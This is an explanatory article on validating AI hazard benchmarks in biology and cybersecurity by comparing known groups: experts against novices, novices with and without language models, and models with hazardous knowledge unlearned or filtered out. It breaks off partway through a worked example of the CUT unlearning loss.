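# Known-groups validation of AI hazard benchmarks: experts, novices and modified models

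## What a known-groups check is and what its result can show

A hazard benchmark tests knowledge or skills that could help someone cause severe harm, for example by building a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid's control systems. Researchers give these tests to large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots), and developers consider the scores when deciding whether to release a model. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes four such biology benchmarks in its safety assessment of Beam, a model that anyone can download.

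The scores help with that decision only if the test measures the right capability. A high score on a virology test might require the practical knowledge that an attacker would need, or just a good memory for textbooks. Researchers can't find out by comparing the scores with a record of attacks, so they look for indirect evidence, often with a known-groups check. They give the test to groups already believed to differ in the capability and see whether the scores differ too. Virologists should outscore people who have never worked in a laboratory, and a model should outscore a copy of itself from which engineers have removed the dangerous knowledge.

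### Five hazard benchmarks

The five tests below cover biology, chemistry and computer security. The question counts for the last four refer to the releases Reflection AI used.

| Test | Content | Format | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) | Knowledge related to biological weapons (1,520 questions), cyberattacks (2,225) and chemical weapons (412) | Four options, one correct | Share of correct answers |
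| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology | Four to ten statements per question, several possibly correct; 279 questions, 172 of them with images | Exact match |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Laboratory methods and troubleshooting with human pathogens of biosecurity concern | Four to ten statements per question; 100 text questions | Exact match |
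| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in molecular biology, biochemistry and cell biology | Four to ten statements per question; 200 text questions | Exact match |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | Advanced research problems, grouped into 46 scenarios | Short written answers; 96 text questions | Grading against an expert rubric |

Exact-match scoring gives credit only when the test-taker selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose a question lists six statements and three are true. Someone who picks two of the three gets nothing, and so does someone who picks all three and adds a false one. If S is the set of true statements in a question and Ŝ the set that the test-taker selects, then

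accuracy = (number of questions with Ŝ = S) ÷ (number of questions).

This rule magnifies small differences in knowledge. A person who judges each of six statements correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right about 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). At 80% per statement, the figure is 26%. A 10-point difference in knowledge becomes a 27-point difference in score, so the size of a gap on one of these tests depends partly on the scoring rule.

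WCB answers are free text, so Reflection AI had three language models grade each one against the rubric by majority vote. It took its VCT questions from a July 2026 release. Some months earlier, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people and models a different release of the VCT in the same select-all format. Scores from the two releases are not strictly interchangeable.

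The "proxy" in WMDP's name refers to its questions, which cover precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous knowledge. For example, research on making pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses, and an infection mechanism is one component of a cyberweapon. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, avoided questions on the most dangerous knowledge itself because making them public would help attackers. In their interpretation, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps.

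### Why the evidence has to be indirect

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with the outcome it should predict. An employer who has job applicants manipulate blocks wants to know who will be a good worker, and after a year he can check how the high scorers turned out. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which gave psychologists their standard account of the problem, calls such an outcome a criterion. For a hazard benchmark, the criterion would be something like the harm that people do with the help of each model. But severe attacks are too rare to correlate with benchmark scores, and no researcher could stage one.

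A second way to validate a test is by its content. The test-maker defines the universe of relevant questions and draws a systematic sample from it, as a teacher might draw spelling words from a set list. This also fails for hazard benchmarks. Experts do not agree on everything an attacker would need to know, and test-makers leave out the part that experts would most readily agree on. Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled material from WMDP, and the VCT excludes explicitly hazardous content. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that when neither a criterion nor a universe of content is fully adequate, the investigator has to argue from several kinds of indirect evidence.

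One closer substitute for the missing criterion is uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that access to an AI system causes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of uplift in a physical laboratory, the largest and longest of its type. It concludes that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much the models help with laboratory work, which is a good reason to interpret benchmark scores cautiously. But the trial covers only novices, a fixed set of tasks and the models of one period, and what it tests is far short of an attack.

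Expert judgement is a weaker substitute than it looks. Cronbach and Meehl imagine an investigator checking a test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist finds a patient generally easy-going but rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Such a rating may be no better a sample of the trait than the test is. The same worry applies when a biosecurity specialist reads a few conversations with a model and judges it dangerous.

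### Constructs, reference groups and the origin of the method

A test's construct is the capability it is meant to measure, which nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute that investigators postulate and assume to show up in test performance. A construct implies, with some probability, that "whoever has this attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y". For the VCT, one such prediction might be that a person or model with practical knowledge of virology will usually spot why a cell culture has failed.

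Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, distinguish three related constructs for trainee doctors learning lumbar puncture, the insertion of a needle into the lower spine: knowing the risks of the procedure, being able to carry it out, and working well with the team in the room. Each needs its own kind of test. In virology, reciting facts, diagnosing a failed experiment on paper and making the experiment work at the bench are similarly distinct. Cook and Hatala add that validity is a property of an interpretation of the scores, never of the test itself. A good VCT score could therefore be sound evidence that a model can troubleshoot on paper but poor evidence that it could guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

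A reference group is a set of people or models whose capability level researchers treat as known before the test. Cronbach and Meehl's example comes from Thurstone and Chave, who devised a scale of attitudes toward the church and showed that church members and people who did not attend church scored differently on it. Attendance was not the criterion of attitude, since some people go to church for company or out of habit, and some devout people stay at home. But if the two groups had scored alike, that would have cast serious doubt on the scale.

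The groups' scores should overlap. Cronbach and Meehl expect only a coarse match between group and score, and they treat too close a match as a warning. Older children should do better on intelligence-test items, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age among primary-school pupils would be suspect because it would measure little besides age. A virology test that sorted people perfectly by job title would be suspect for the same reason, since some students know more about cell culture than some professors.

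Imperfect groups can still help establish a good test. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because its scores tended to agree with schoolteachers' opinions of their pupils. Cronbach and Meehl note that, decades later, a psychologist would trust a test that gave a child an IQ of 135 over three teachers who called the child stupid. They compare this with the thermometer, which people first checked against the sense of touch and later trusted more than touch. In both cases, much more evidence had accumulated by the time people made that change. Hazard benchmarks are a few years old and have much less evidence behind them.

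Hattie and Cooksey set out a procedure for the known-groups method in 1984, in *Procedures for Assessing the Validities of Tests Using the "Known-Groups" Method*. They start from the premise that scores on a valid test should discriminate between groups that, in theory, differ. The comparison has since become routine in some fields, probably because it takes few resources. Of 417 studies of simulation-based tests for health professionals that Cook and Hatala reviewed, 306 (73%) compared experts with novices, and 138 of those 306 offered no other evidence of validity.

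*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. Only 32.4% compared the models with a human baseline, and a human baseline alone is not enough for a known-groups check. An expert baseline, the score of qualified people under stated conditions, shows how a model did relative to experts. To learn whether expertise affects scores on the test, researchers also need the scores of people without it.

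### The procedure

A known-groups check has five steps.

1. State the construct, narrowly enough to exclude something. "Knowledge of biology" fits almost any test with biological vocabulary in it, whereas "ability to troubleshoot experiments with viruses" excludes a student who has only read the textbook.

2. Choose the groups on grounds independent of the test. For people, these might be degrees or years at the bench. For models, they might be the documents that went into training. Zhang and colleagues classed their participants as biology novices from the participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. Self-report is not very strong evidence, but it owes nothing to the benchmark scores.

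3. Predict the direction and rough size of the gap before looking at the results. The prediction should also cover the main rival explanation, meaning some other difference between the groups that would separate their scores. If the rival leads to the same prediction, it is better to find out at this stage, while it is still possible to choose other groups.

4. Test both groups under equal conditions. This is harder than it sounds. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. The novices worked under their own limits, which ran to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Question sets can differ as well: according to Reflection AI, the human reference scores for the MBCT and HPCT come from experts who answered subsets matched to their own specialities, while the models answered everything.

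5. Compare the scores with the prediction.

Two measures of separation are useful for comparing the groups. The first is the difference in means, the high group's average score minus the low group's. The second is the probability that a random member of the high group outscores a random member of the low group, with a tie counting as half. This probability is 0.5 if the groups do not differ, 1 if every member of the high group outscores every member of the low group, and below 0.5 if the supposedly weaker group does better.

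Suppose four experts score 15, 25, 35 and 45%, and four novices score 5, 10, 20 and 25%. The means are 30% and 15%, a difference of 15 points. Of the 16 possible expert-novice pairs, the expert scores higher in 13 and ties in one. Counting the tie as half, the probability that a randomly chosen expert outscores a randomly chosen novice is 13.5 ÷ 16, or about 0.84. If the best expert scored 85% instead of 45%, the difference in means would rise to 25 points, but the probability would stay the same because that expert already outscored every novice. The difference in means shows how far apart the groups are, though one outlier can change it a lot. The probability shows how much the groups overlap, but ignores how large each win is. For two normal distributions of equal spread with means one standard deviation apart, it is about 0.76. When a single model is compared with one altered copy, each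 group has only one member, so researchers have to rely on the difference in scores.

### How much a separation is worth

Cook and Hatala illustrate the method's central weakness with an extreme hypothetical example. A test meant to measure suturing skill measures sterile technique instead. An investigator gives it to third-year medical students and to attending physicians, the senior doctors on a ward. The attendings do better, as they would on nearly any test of hospital work, and the investigator concludes that the test measures suturing. Readers can see the mistake only because Cook and Hatala have told them what the test measures. In practice, an investigator has only the scores, which are consistent with the test measuring either skill.

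A likelihood ratio makes the problem exact. It compares how probable the result would be if the test were valid with how probable it would be if a rival explanation were true:

likelihood ratio = P(groups separate, if the test is valid) ÷ P(groups separate, if the rival is true).

The odds in favour of validity after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

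Suppose a test is meant to measure practical virology, and the rival explanation is that it measures general knowledge of biology. Researchers compare virologists with people who have never studied biology. Using invented probabilities, a valid virology test would separate the two groups 95% of the time, and a test of general biology would do so 90% of the time, because virologists know far more biology of every sort. If the groups do separate, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which should raise someone's confidence in the test from 50% to 51%. Even if the gap in scores were enormous and highly statistically significant, the researchers would learn almost nothing about which of the two capabilities the test measures.

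If the researchers instead compared virologists with equally trained biologists who work on, for example, plants or yeast, a test of general biology would separate the groups only 20% of the time. If a valid test still separated them 95% of the time, the ratio would be 4.75, and confidence would rise from 50% to 83%. The 95% is generous because similar groups are harder to tell apart, but even at 70% the ratio would be 3.5, far higher than in the first comparison. A smaller gap can therefore be much stronger evidence when the groups are well chosen.

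Predicting the size of the gap helps for the same reason. In the first comparison, researchers would expect some gap under either explanation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gap of more than 20 points would occur 60% of the time with a valid test and 15% of the time with a test of general biology. Observing a gap that large would then give a ratio of 4 from the same two groups. But someone has to defend those percentages, and there is usually little to base them on for a new benchmark.

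Each rival explanation needs its own ratio. Comparing virologists with plant biologists gives fairly good evidence against the explanation that the test measures general biology knowledge. It gives much weaker evidence against familiarity with virologists' jargon, or against motivation if the virologists happen to care more about doing well on a virology test. Cronbach and Meehl show how further evidence can eliminate a rival. Their imaginary test X correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, so it could measure either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Patients diagnosed with an anxiety state have the highest average score of four groups, and X has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values. These near-zero correlations are hard to explain if X measures ambition, and they support the anxiety interpretation as much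 as the difference between the groups does.

The calculation simplifies by treating "valid" and "measures general biology" as exclusive, when a real test is probably some of both. Cook and Hatala regard validity as a matter of degree. The ratio is more useful for choosing which comparisons to run than for estimating a final probability.

### When the groups do not separate

Failing a known-groups check can be more informative than passing it. In the first invented comparison, a valid test fails to separate virologists from people without biology 5% of the time, and a test of general biology fails 10% of the time. The ratio is 0.5, so a failure lowers confidence in the test from 50% to 33%, whereas a success would have raised it by about one percentage point. In the second comparison the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or one sixteenth, and confidence drops to about 6%. Cook and Hatala call success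 weak evidence of validity and failure to find the expected difference powerful evidence against it. A gap between groups that should score equally also counts against a test. If two groups with the same experience of virology score very differently because one has taken more multiple-choice exams, the benchmark is partly measuring exam technique.

At even starting odds, the first comparison would produce an informative failure only 7.5% of the time. The other 92.5% of the time, researchers would see a separation and learn almost nothing from it.

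The argument also assumes that the groups differ in the ability being tested. If the "virologists" were epidemiologists who had not done lab work in years, equal scores would point to a poor choice of group rather than a fault in the test. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same ambiguity when two tests that should correlate do not. Either test may be at fault, or the researchers' idea of the construct may be wrong, and they cannot tell which from the missing correlation alone.

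Finally, the test has to be sensitive enough to reveal a real difference between the groups. With a handful of people and a few dozen questions, chance can hide it. Suppose that in such a study a valid test would separate the groups only 50% of the time and a test of general biology 45% of the time (again, invented figures). A failure to separate them then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.55, about 0.91, and confidence that the test is valid falls only from 50% to 48%. Very hard questions can also hide a difference, because experts and novices who both get nearly everything wrong will score alike even if their knowledge differs.

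## Experts against novices

Zhang and colleagues report both expert and novice scores for several biology benchmarks. The measured gap depends a good deal on how researchers collect the expert scores.

### Building an expert baseline

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks done in code, such as programming a liquid-handling robot, required its experts to have a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least one year of molecular biology or cloning experience and two years of Python, and the developers checked their résumés. The Python requirement suits the tasks, but it means that any lead these experts have over ordinary novices will partly reflect programming skill.

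SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests new models on the VCT, HPCT, MBCT and WCB, notes that it often gives experts only a subset of the questions, as with the speciality-matched subsets of the MBCT. Matching questions to specialities can change the expert baseline a lot. Suppose virologists get 30% of questions right in their own speciality and 10% elsewhere, and each speciality makes up a fifth of the test. Their baseline is 30% on matched questions, but would be 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14% on the whole test. If novices score 5% on both, the virologists lead by 25 points on matched questions and 9 points on the whole test.

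A matched baseline is reasonable if it is meant to represent a team of specialists who pass each problem to the right colleague. It is less suitable for a known-groups check, because novices don't get questions matched to what they know.

Time limits and permitted resources vary too. The ABC-Bench experts had up to five hours per task, while Zhang and colleagues' experts had at most 30 minutes per question. Both groups had to work without AI. The ABC-Bench developers enforced this with screenshots from Upwork, a platform for hiring freelancers, and by comparing each submission with AI models' answers. Without such checks, some scores attributed to experts might reflect answers written by AI.

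Participants earned $200 for each finished task, which comes to $40 an hour for someone who uses all five hours and $100 an hour for someone who finishes in two, so the flat fee rewards speed. Hourly pay gives people no reason to hurry and, without a bonus for correct answers, little reason to try hard.

Finally, researchers have to reduce the experts' scores to one number. Suppose five experts score 5, 10, 15, 20 and 60%, and a model scores 18%. The model is above the median expert (15%), below the mean (22%) and far below the best, and it has outscored 60% of them. All four descriptions are correct, and published baselines use all four:

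- The ABC-Bench baseline is the experts' mean score.
- For the MBCT, Reflection AI quotes SecureBio's statement that 33% is above the median expert. For WCB, the corresponding statement is that 14% is above the mean PhD-level biologist.
- Zhang and colleagues recount that a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the VCT.
- *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design research experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task.

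TasteVal shows how demanding a baseline can be, although it is not a hazard benchmark. Its 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks, and the developers paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. At least two people then attempted each task. Taking the better of two attempts raises a baseline even if nobody becomes more skilled. The higher of two independent scores from the same normal distribution is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean.

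*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires a published human baseline to include at least the number of participants and their qualifications, including the experts' fields and their education or professional experience. A developer following the standard could not write "expert" without naming the field. These details would not reveal whether the baseline used matched questions or a best-of-two rule, and either could change the baseline by more than the differences between models that people use it to interpret.

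### The novices' scores

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups. Ten people, mostly from outside the sciences, worked on the written and multiple-choice tests over two months. Their degrees were in subjects such as English literature, film and sociology. Another 47 people with backgrounds in science or engineering and some Python experience took the coding tasks, usually one each.

In the control condition, participants worked without language models. They could search the web but had to avoid AI features such as Google's automatic summaries. In the treatment condition, they had several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The ten people who took the written tests switched conditions with each task. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 coders to a condition and a task.

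Participants had up to 90 minutes per question on the VCT, HPCT and MBCT, and six hours on WCB. Every 30 minutes they submitted their best guess and rated their confidence in it. They could stop once they had made no real progress since the previous checkpoint. The researchers used 60 VCT questions, 40 each from the HPCT and MBCT, and 20 from WCB, with two participants per question.

| Test | Novices without models | Experts without models | Novices with models |
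|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 22.2% | 27.7% |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 31.0% | 41.3% |
| MBCT | below 25.3% | 32.5% | 25.3% |

Experts led unaided novices by 17.1 points on the VCT and 20.6 points on the HPCT. These averages are based on few answers. If unaided novices gave half of the 120 VCT answers, their 5.1% score amounts to about three correct answers.

Some novices also had experience related to biology. One was studying for a master's degree in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. Another participant cited "my past wet lab work" when explaining how they approached a question from LAB-Bench, a broader test of biology research skills. Such experience would tend to narrow the gap between the groups, so it cannot explain why experts did better.

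On WCB, the experts' low mean score limits how far they could outscore novices. If 14% is above that mean, the experts' average lead must be less than 14 points, even over someone who gets every question wrong.

### The MBCT as a control

The MBCT covers routine molecular biology, which makes it a useful control for the VCT and HPCT. If experts outscore novices by about as much on the MBCT as on questions about viruses and dangerous pathogens, then any hard biology test in this format would probably show a similar gap. The gap on the VCT and HPCT would then be no evidence that those tests measure anything specific to hazard.

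Zhang and colleagues give the unaided novices' MBCT score only in a chart, but it must be below 25.3%, the score of the novices with models, who outperformed them. Experts scored 32.5%, so they led the unaided novices by more than 7.2 points. The MBCT gap would equal the VCT gap if unaided novices scored 15.4%, and the HPCT gap if they scored 11.9%. Both scores are plausible for people who scored 10.4% on the HPCT, which has the same select-all format. On the stated figures, the experts' lead on routine biology could therefore be as large as their lead on pathogens. Until someone rules that out, the VCT and HPCT gaps should not count as evidence of a hazard-specific capability.

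A smaller gap on the MBCT would not rule it out either. The two tests have different experts, who may differ in skill or in how closely their questions match their work. The MBCT may also be easier to answer by searching the web. A proper control would have the same virologists and the same novices take both tests, with questions drawn at random from each. The researchers could then subtract the virologists' lead over the novices on the MBCT from their lead on the VCT, which would remove the effect of anything that helps the virologists equally on both tests.

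An equal gap would not show that the VCT is a bad test. Much virology is molecular biology done on viruses, so general laboratory training should raise scores on a test of practical virology. But other evidence would be needed to show that the VCT also measures skill specific to virology.

### Other differences between the groups

Experts and novices differ in many ways besides practical skill with viruses, and some of these differences are better rival explanations than others.

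The novices scored much lower than the experts despite having at least three times as long per question, so time is a poor explanation for the gap. More time would probably not have helped the novices much, since scores in the control condition stayed largely flat across checkpoints.

General schooling is also a weak explanation for the gap in scores between experts and novices. Three of the ten novices had master's degrees, in English literature, psychology and creative writing, so they were used to difficult reading. But they lacked scientific schooling, which raises scores on every biology test.

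Familiarity with scientific papers is harder to dismiss. After each task, participants wrote about what had blocked them. One person working on an HPCT question without models found the available sources "far too complex for me to understand" and thought a language model could have simplified the terms. This participant mostly eliminated answer choices that looked wrong. Another, on the VCT, compared the process to a logic puzzle. Such participants might fail a question because they can't understand the literature, even if the question requires no bench experience. A bioinformatician who has never handled a virus could read the same papers without trouble.

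Motivation might also matter. Most participants in the written tasks were in-person staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues reasonably cite this as a reason to think that they did not cheat, but it is equally a reason to think that some did not try very hard. Participants could stop when they felt stuck, and someone with no background in virology will feel stuck early. Experts may persist for longer if they see a question as a test of their professional competence.

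Matching questions to each expert's speciality gives the experts an advantage that other virologists would lack, and its size depends on how the researchers assigned the questions. If some of the experts also helped write or select the test questions, that could explain part of the gap between experts and novices.

Researchers could easily remove some of these differences by paying both groups for correct answers, giving them equal time and drawing their questions at random. Differences in scientific schooling and familiarity with papers would remain, because people acquire both on the way to becoming virologists.

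### Does the comparison add anything?

Cook and Hatala, whose example of a suturing test that really measured sterile technique illustrates the problem, give expert–novice comparisons a small place in validation. They describe a framework by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, in which a decision based on a test depends on four inferences. Applied to the VCT, these would be:

1. Scoring: the recorded score captures how well the test-taker answered.
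2. Generalisation: these questions represent the wider set that the developers could have asked.
3. Extrapolation: performance on the test reflects performance in a laboratory.
4. Decision: that performance is a sound basis for acting, for example by withholding a model.

Expert–novice comparisons are one of several kinds of evidence for the third inference. Even a perfect result would not support the fourth, which developers care about most.

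Cook and Hatala also compare educational tests with medical ones. A test score can be strongly associated with a condition without being a good basis for every decision. Levels of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, are strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening, partly because levels are often raised in men without cancer, which leads to unnecessary biopsies. The test is still useful for monitoring men after treatment.

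A hazard benchmark could easily separate experts from novices and still put two similar models in the wrong order. A developer needs to know whether a new model would help an attacker appreciably more than the previous one did, and the two models may differ far less than a virologist and a film graduate do. Cook and Hatala note that the reliability of a test tends to be lower in more homogeneous groups.

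These are good reasons not to treat an expert–novice gap as validation, but weaker reasons to skip the comparison, because some plausible faults would make a test fail it. For example, if the answers to the VCT were easy to find online, novices with a search engine and 90 minutes should have come close to the experts. If careful reasoning about the answer choices were enough, people used to close reading should also have done well, but they got about one question in 20 right.

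The gap is therefore decent evidence against the explanations that the VCT mostly measures exam technique or skill at searching the web. Searching is a realistic worry because a few participants found questions posted in full online, though these came from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of difficult academic questions. The gap is almost no evidence against the explanation that the VCT measures general knowledge of biology. How much the comparison adds depends on which explanation seemed most worrying beforehand. For a new benchmark with public questions, that might well be searchability, and then a comparison with novices is worth running.

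### Groups in between

Plant biologists are a better comparison group than people without a biology background, as the earlier likelihood ratios showed. The table gives invented VCT scores for both groups and for virologists under each explanation.

| Group | If the VCT measures practical virology | If the VCT measures general biology |
|---|---|---|
| People without biology | 5% | 5% |
| Plant biologists | 9% | 20% |
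| Virologists | 22% | 22% |

Only the middle row is informative, because the top and bottom rows are identical. Testing more novices and virologists would measure the gap between them more precisely but would not make it informative.

A second test strengthens the design. Suppose virologists score 22% on the VCT and 24% on the MBCT, while molecular biologists who do not work on viruses score 12% and 33% (again, invented figures). The virologists lead by 10 points on the VCT and trail by 9 on the MBCT. Greater motivation or better general training would help a group on both tests, so neither could produce this reversal alone. This would be good evidence that the tests measure partly different things, even though the VCT gap is smaller than the one between virologists and novices.

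This comparison cannot rule out that the VCT measures familiarity with virology papers, since virologists read more of them than molecular biologists do. Testing that explanation would require comparing computational virologists, who read the literature but may never have grown a virus, with experienced technicians, who grow viruses every week and may read few papers. The technicians should score higher if the VCT measures practical skill, and the computational virologists should score higher if it measures book knowledge. A technician who can rescue a failing culture but cannot explain how on a written test would complicate the result, but would also show that the VCT can underestimate practical ability, which is how people interpret its scores.

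The 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds in Zhang and colleagues' study were close to an intermediate group. But they took the coding tasks, while the other ten participants took the written tests, so the study cannot show whether a science background raises VCT scores.

Intermediate groups also matter for practical reasons. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novice uplift is probably the wrong measure for existential risk and that uplift to experts matters more. A commenter expects the main uplift in 2027 and 2028 to go to people with roughly a bachelor's degree in biology or chemistry who are good at using AI. These are opinions rather than findings, but if the commenter is right, comparing experts with novices leaves out the people most relevant to the risk.

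The main obstacle is probably the cost of recruitment. Plant biologists should be no harder to hire than virologists, but each extra group costs about as much as the first, and developers who mainly want a human score to report alongside the model's have little reason to pay for another.

### Novices with and without language models

Zhang and colleagues mainly compared novices with and without access to language models. Access raised the average score from 5.1% to 27.7% on the VCT and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the HPCT. Across all the tests, they estimate that access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but multiplying the odds by 4.16 raises accuracy by a smaller factor. For example, an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%,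 roughly 3.5 times the original. This fits their adjusted estimate of an increase from about 5% to over 17%.

Only the coding tasks had random assignment. On an ABC-Bench task about gene fragments, participants with models averaged 77.8% and those without averaged 16.7%. Participants with models also did better on the robot-programming task, while both groups scored zero on a third task. On Long-Form Virology, a multi-part design exercise lasting up to 13 hours, the group without models scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

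Expert–novice comparisons are hard to interpret because the groups can also differ in schooling, talent and diligence. Here, participants were randomly assigned to work with or without models, so these traits should be similar in both groups apart from chance. The researchers can therefore attribute a large difference in scores to the models, or to something that came with them, such as the expectation of doing better. They could not hide from participants who had a model, and no placebo exists.

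The alternating design on the written tests is somewhat weaker. Each person worked both with and without a model, which cancels stable differences between people. But the questions differed between conditions, and what people learned from a model could help them later when they worked without one. That carry-over would shrink the measured effect, so it is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase on the VCT.

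Neither design can establish what the test measures. Novices with language models cannot serve as a reference group, because the study is meant to measure how capable the models make them. Models are known to be good at these tests. On the HPCT, models working alone averaged 41.1%, almost the same as novices who used them. About 80% of participants with access asked a model for a direct answer at least once, and someone who copies a model's answer gets the model's score regardless of what the test measures.

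Novices aided by a model outscored experts by 5.5 points on the VCT and 10.3 points on the HPCT. One interpretation is that a novice with a chatbot now has the practical ability of a virologist. Another is that the tests measure something virologists usually have, but which a novice can get from a model without becoming able to do the work. The scores are consistent with both interpretations, though the small effects in the randomised wet-laboratory trial favour the second. An expert-level score may therefore not mean the same thing for a model as it does for an expert.

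Even with random assignment, a flawed task can make a result hard to interpret. Long-Form Virology gave participants the key paper, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model to find and summarise sources. It also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions and had to drop three of the ten grading criteria for the final part. The lack of a gap between participants with and without a model might mean that models do not help with this kind of work, or that the exercise no longer measured it.

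### Grading the tasks instead of the people

Cybersecurity evaluators can validate a benchmark against human ability without recruiting novices. In capture-the-flag contests, teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems, and organisers can record how long the first team took to solve each puzzle. An evaluator can sort the puzzles by that time, or by how many years of experience practitioners think each one requires, and then check whether models solve fewer of the harder ones. This reverses the usual known-groups check, because the evaluator knows the difficulty of the tasks in advance rather than the ability of the test-takers.

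Solving time is a better basis for sorting tasks than experience in one respect, because it is measured, while the number of years a task "requires" is a judgement on which two practitioners may disagree. But the first solving time comes from the fastest team in the contest, so it depends on who entered and has the same bias as a best-attempt baseline.

Suppose a model solves 90% of the puzzles that took people a few minutes, 49% of those that took an hour and 10% of those that took most of a day. It would be tempting to conclude that the longer puzzles need deeper security expertise, which the model lacks. But the same pattern could arise from length alone. If every puzzle consists of equally easy steps and the model completes each step with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it will solve

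- 0.95² ≈ 90% of two-step puzzles,
- 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49% of 14-step puzzles, and
- 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 10% of 45-step puzzles.

No step in this example needs more expertise than any other. A model that became slightly more reliable, completing 99% of steps instead of 95%, would solve 64% of the 45-step puzzles without learning anything new about security.

Evaluators can test this explanation by giving software engineers with no security background both security puzzles and ordinary programming tasks that take skilled people equally long. If the engineers do well on the programming tasks and badly on the puzzles, the puzzles require more than persistence and general skill with computers. A model that does equally well on both probably has that additional ability.

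## Models with hazardous knowledge removed or never learned

Careful recruitment removes only some of the unwanted differences between virologists and novices. Language models allow a much cleaner comparison, because the low group can have the same size and architecture as the high group and almost the same training. Researchers can create an unlearned model by altering a copy of a model so that it no longer shows knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Or they can train two models from scratch in the same way but remove documents on the subject from the training data of one, called the filtered model.

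Equal test conditions are also easier to arrange with models than with people. Both models answer every question in the same format, so researchers don't have to match questions to specialities or worry that discouraged participants will stop early. Researchers also create the difference between the models themselves, so if the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the modification caused it. They don't decide who gets a virology degree, so they can't conclude that the degree caused a gap between human experts and novices.

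It is harder to establish what the modification did. It may have removed harmless knowledge along with the hazardous kind, hidden the hazardous knowledge without removing it, or made the model worse at everything. Researchers who develop these methods usually assume the benchmark is valid and use it to judge whether the modification worked, whereas a known-groups check requires assuming the modification worked in order to judge the benchmark. One set of scores cannot support both conclusions, so the check needs evidence about the modified model from outside the benchmark.

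### Unlearning in the WMDP paper

Li and colleagues released WMDP in 2024, along with a method for lowering a model's score on it. The first version of their paper called the method Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), and it later became known as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes RMU as pushing a model's internal activity in a random direction. CUT instead computes the direction from the model itself.

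A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Li and colleagues assumed that activations encode what a model knows, so they tried to make a model's activations on hazardous text resemble those of a model with only a novice's knowledge. Their method, CUT, has four steps.

1. Find a novice direction. The researchers gave the original model one short prompt telling it that it was a novice at some topic and another telling it that it was an expert. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other:

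   v = M₀(novice prompt) − M₀(expert prompt),

   where M₀(x) stands for the original model's activations on text x at one chosen layer.

2. Move the activations on hazardous text in that direction. The forget loss measures how far the altered model M still is from the target:

   forget loss = average of ‖M(x) − (M₀(x) + c·v)‖² over hazardous texts x.

   The constant c sets how far to move. The researchers used 50.

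3. Hold the activations steady on other text. The retain loss measures how far they have drifted from the original:

   retain loss = average of ‖M(y) − M₀(y)‖² over harmless texts y.

4. Adjust the model's weights to make a weighted sum of the two as small as possible:

   total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss.

An invented example with two activations shows the effect of the weight α. Suppose a hazardous sentence produces activations of (3, 1) in the original model and v is (−0.1, 0.1). Adding 50v, which is (−5, 5), gives a target of (−2, 6), so the forget loss starts at 5² + 5² = 50. Suppose also that a change to the model's weights would move these activations halfway to the target, to (0.5, 3.5), and cut the forget loss to 12.5, but would also move the activations on a harmless sentence from (2, 2) to (2.1, 2), a retain loss of 0.01. With α = 7, the total loss falls from 50 to 12.57,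 so the change is worth making. With α = 5,000, the total rises to 62.5, so training has to find another change that disturbs harmless text less.

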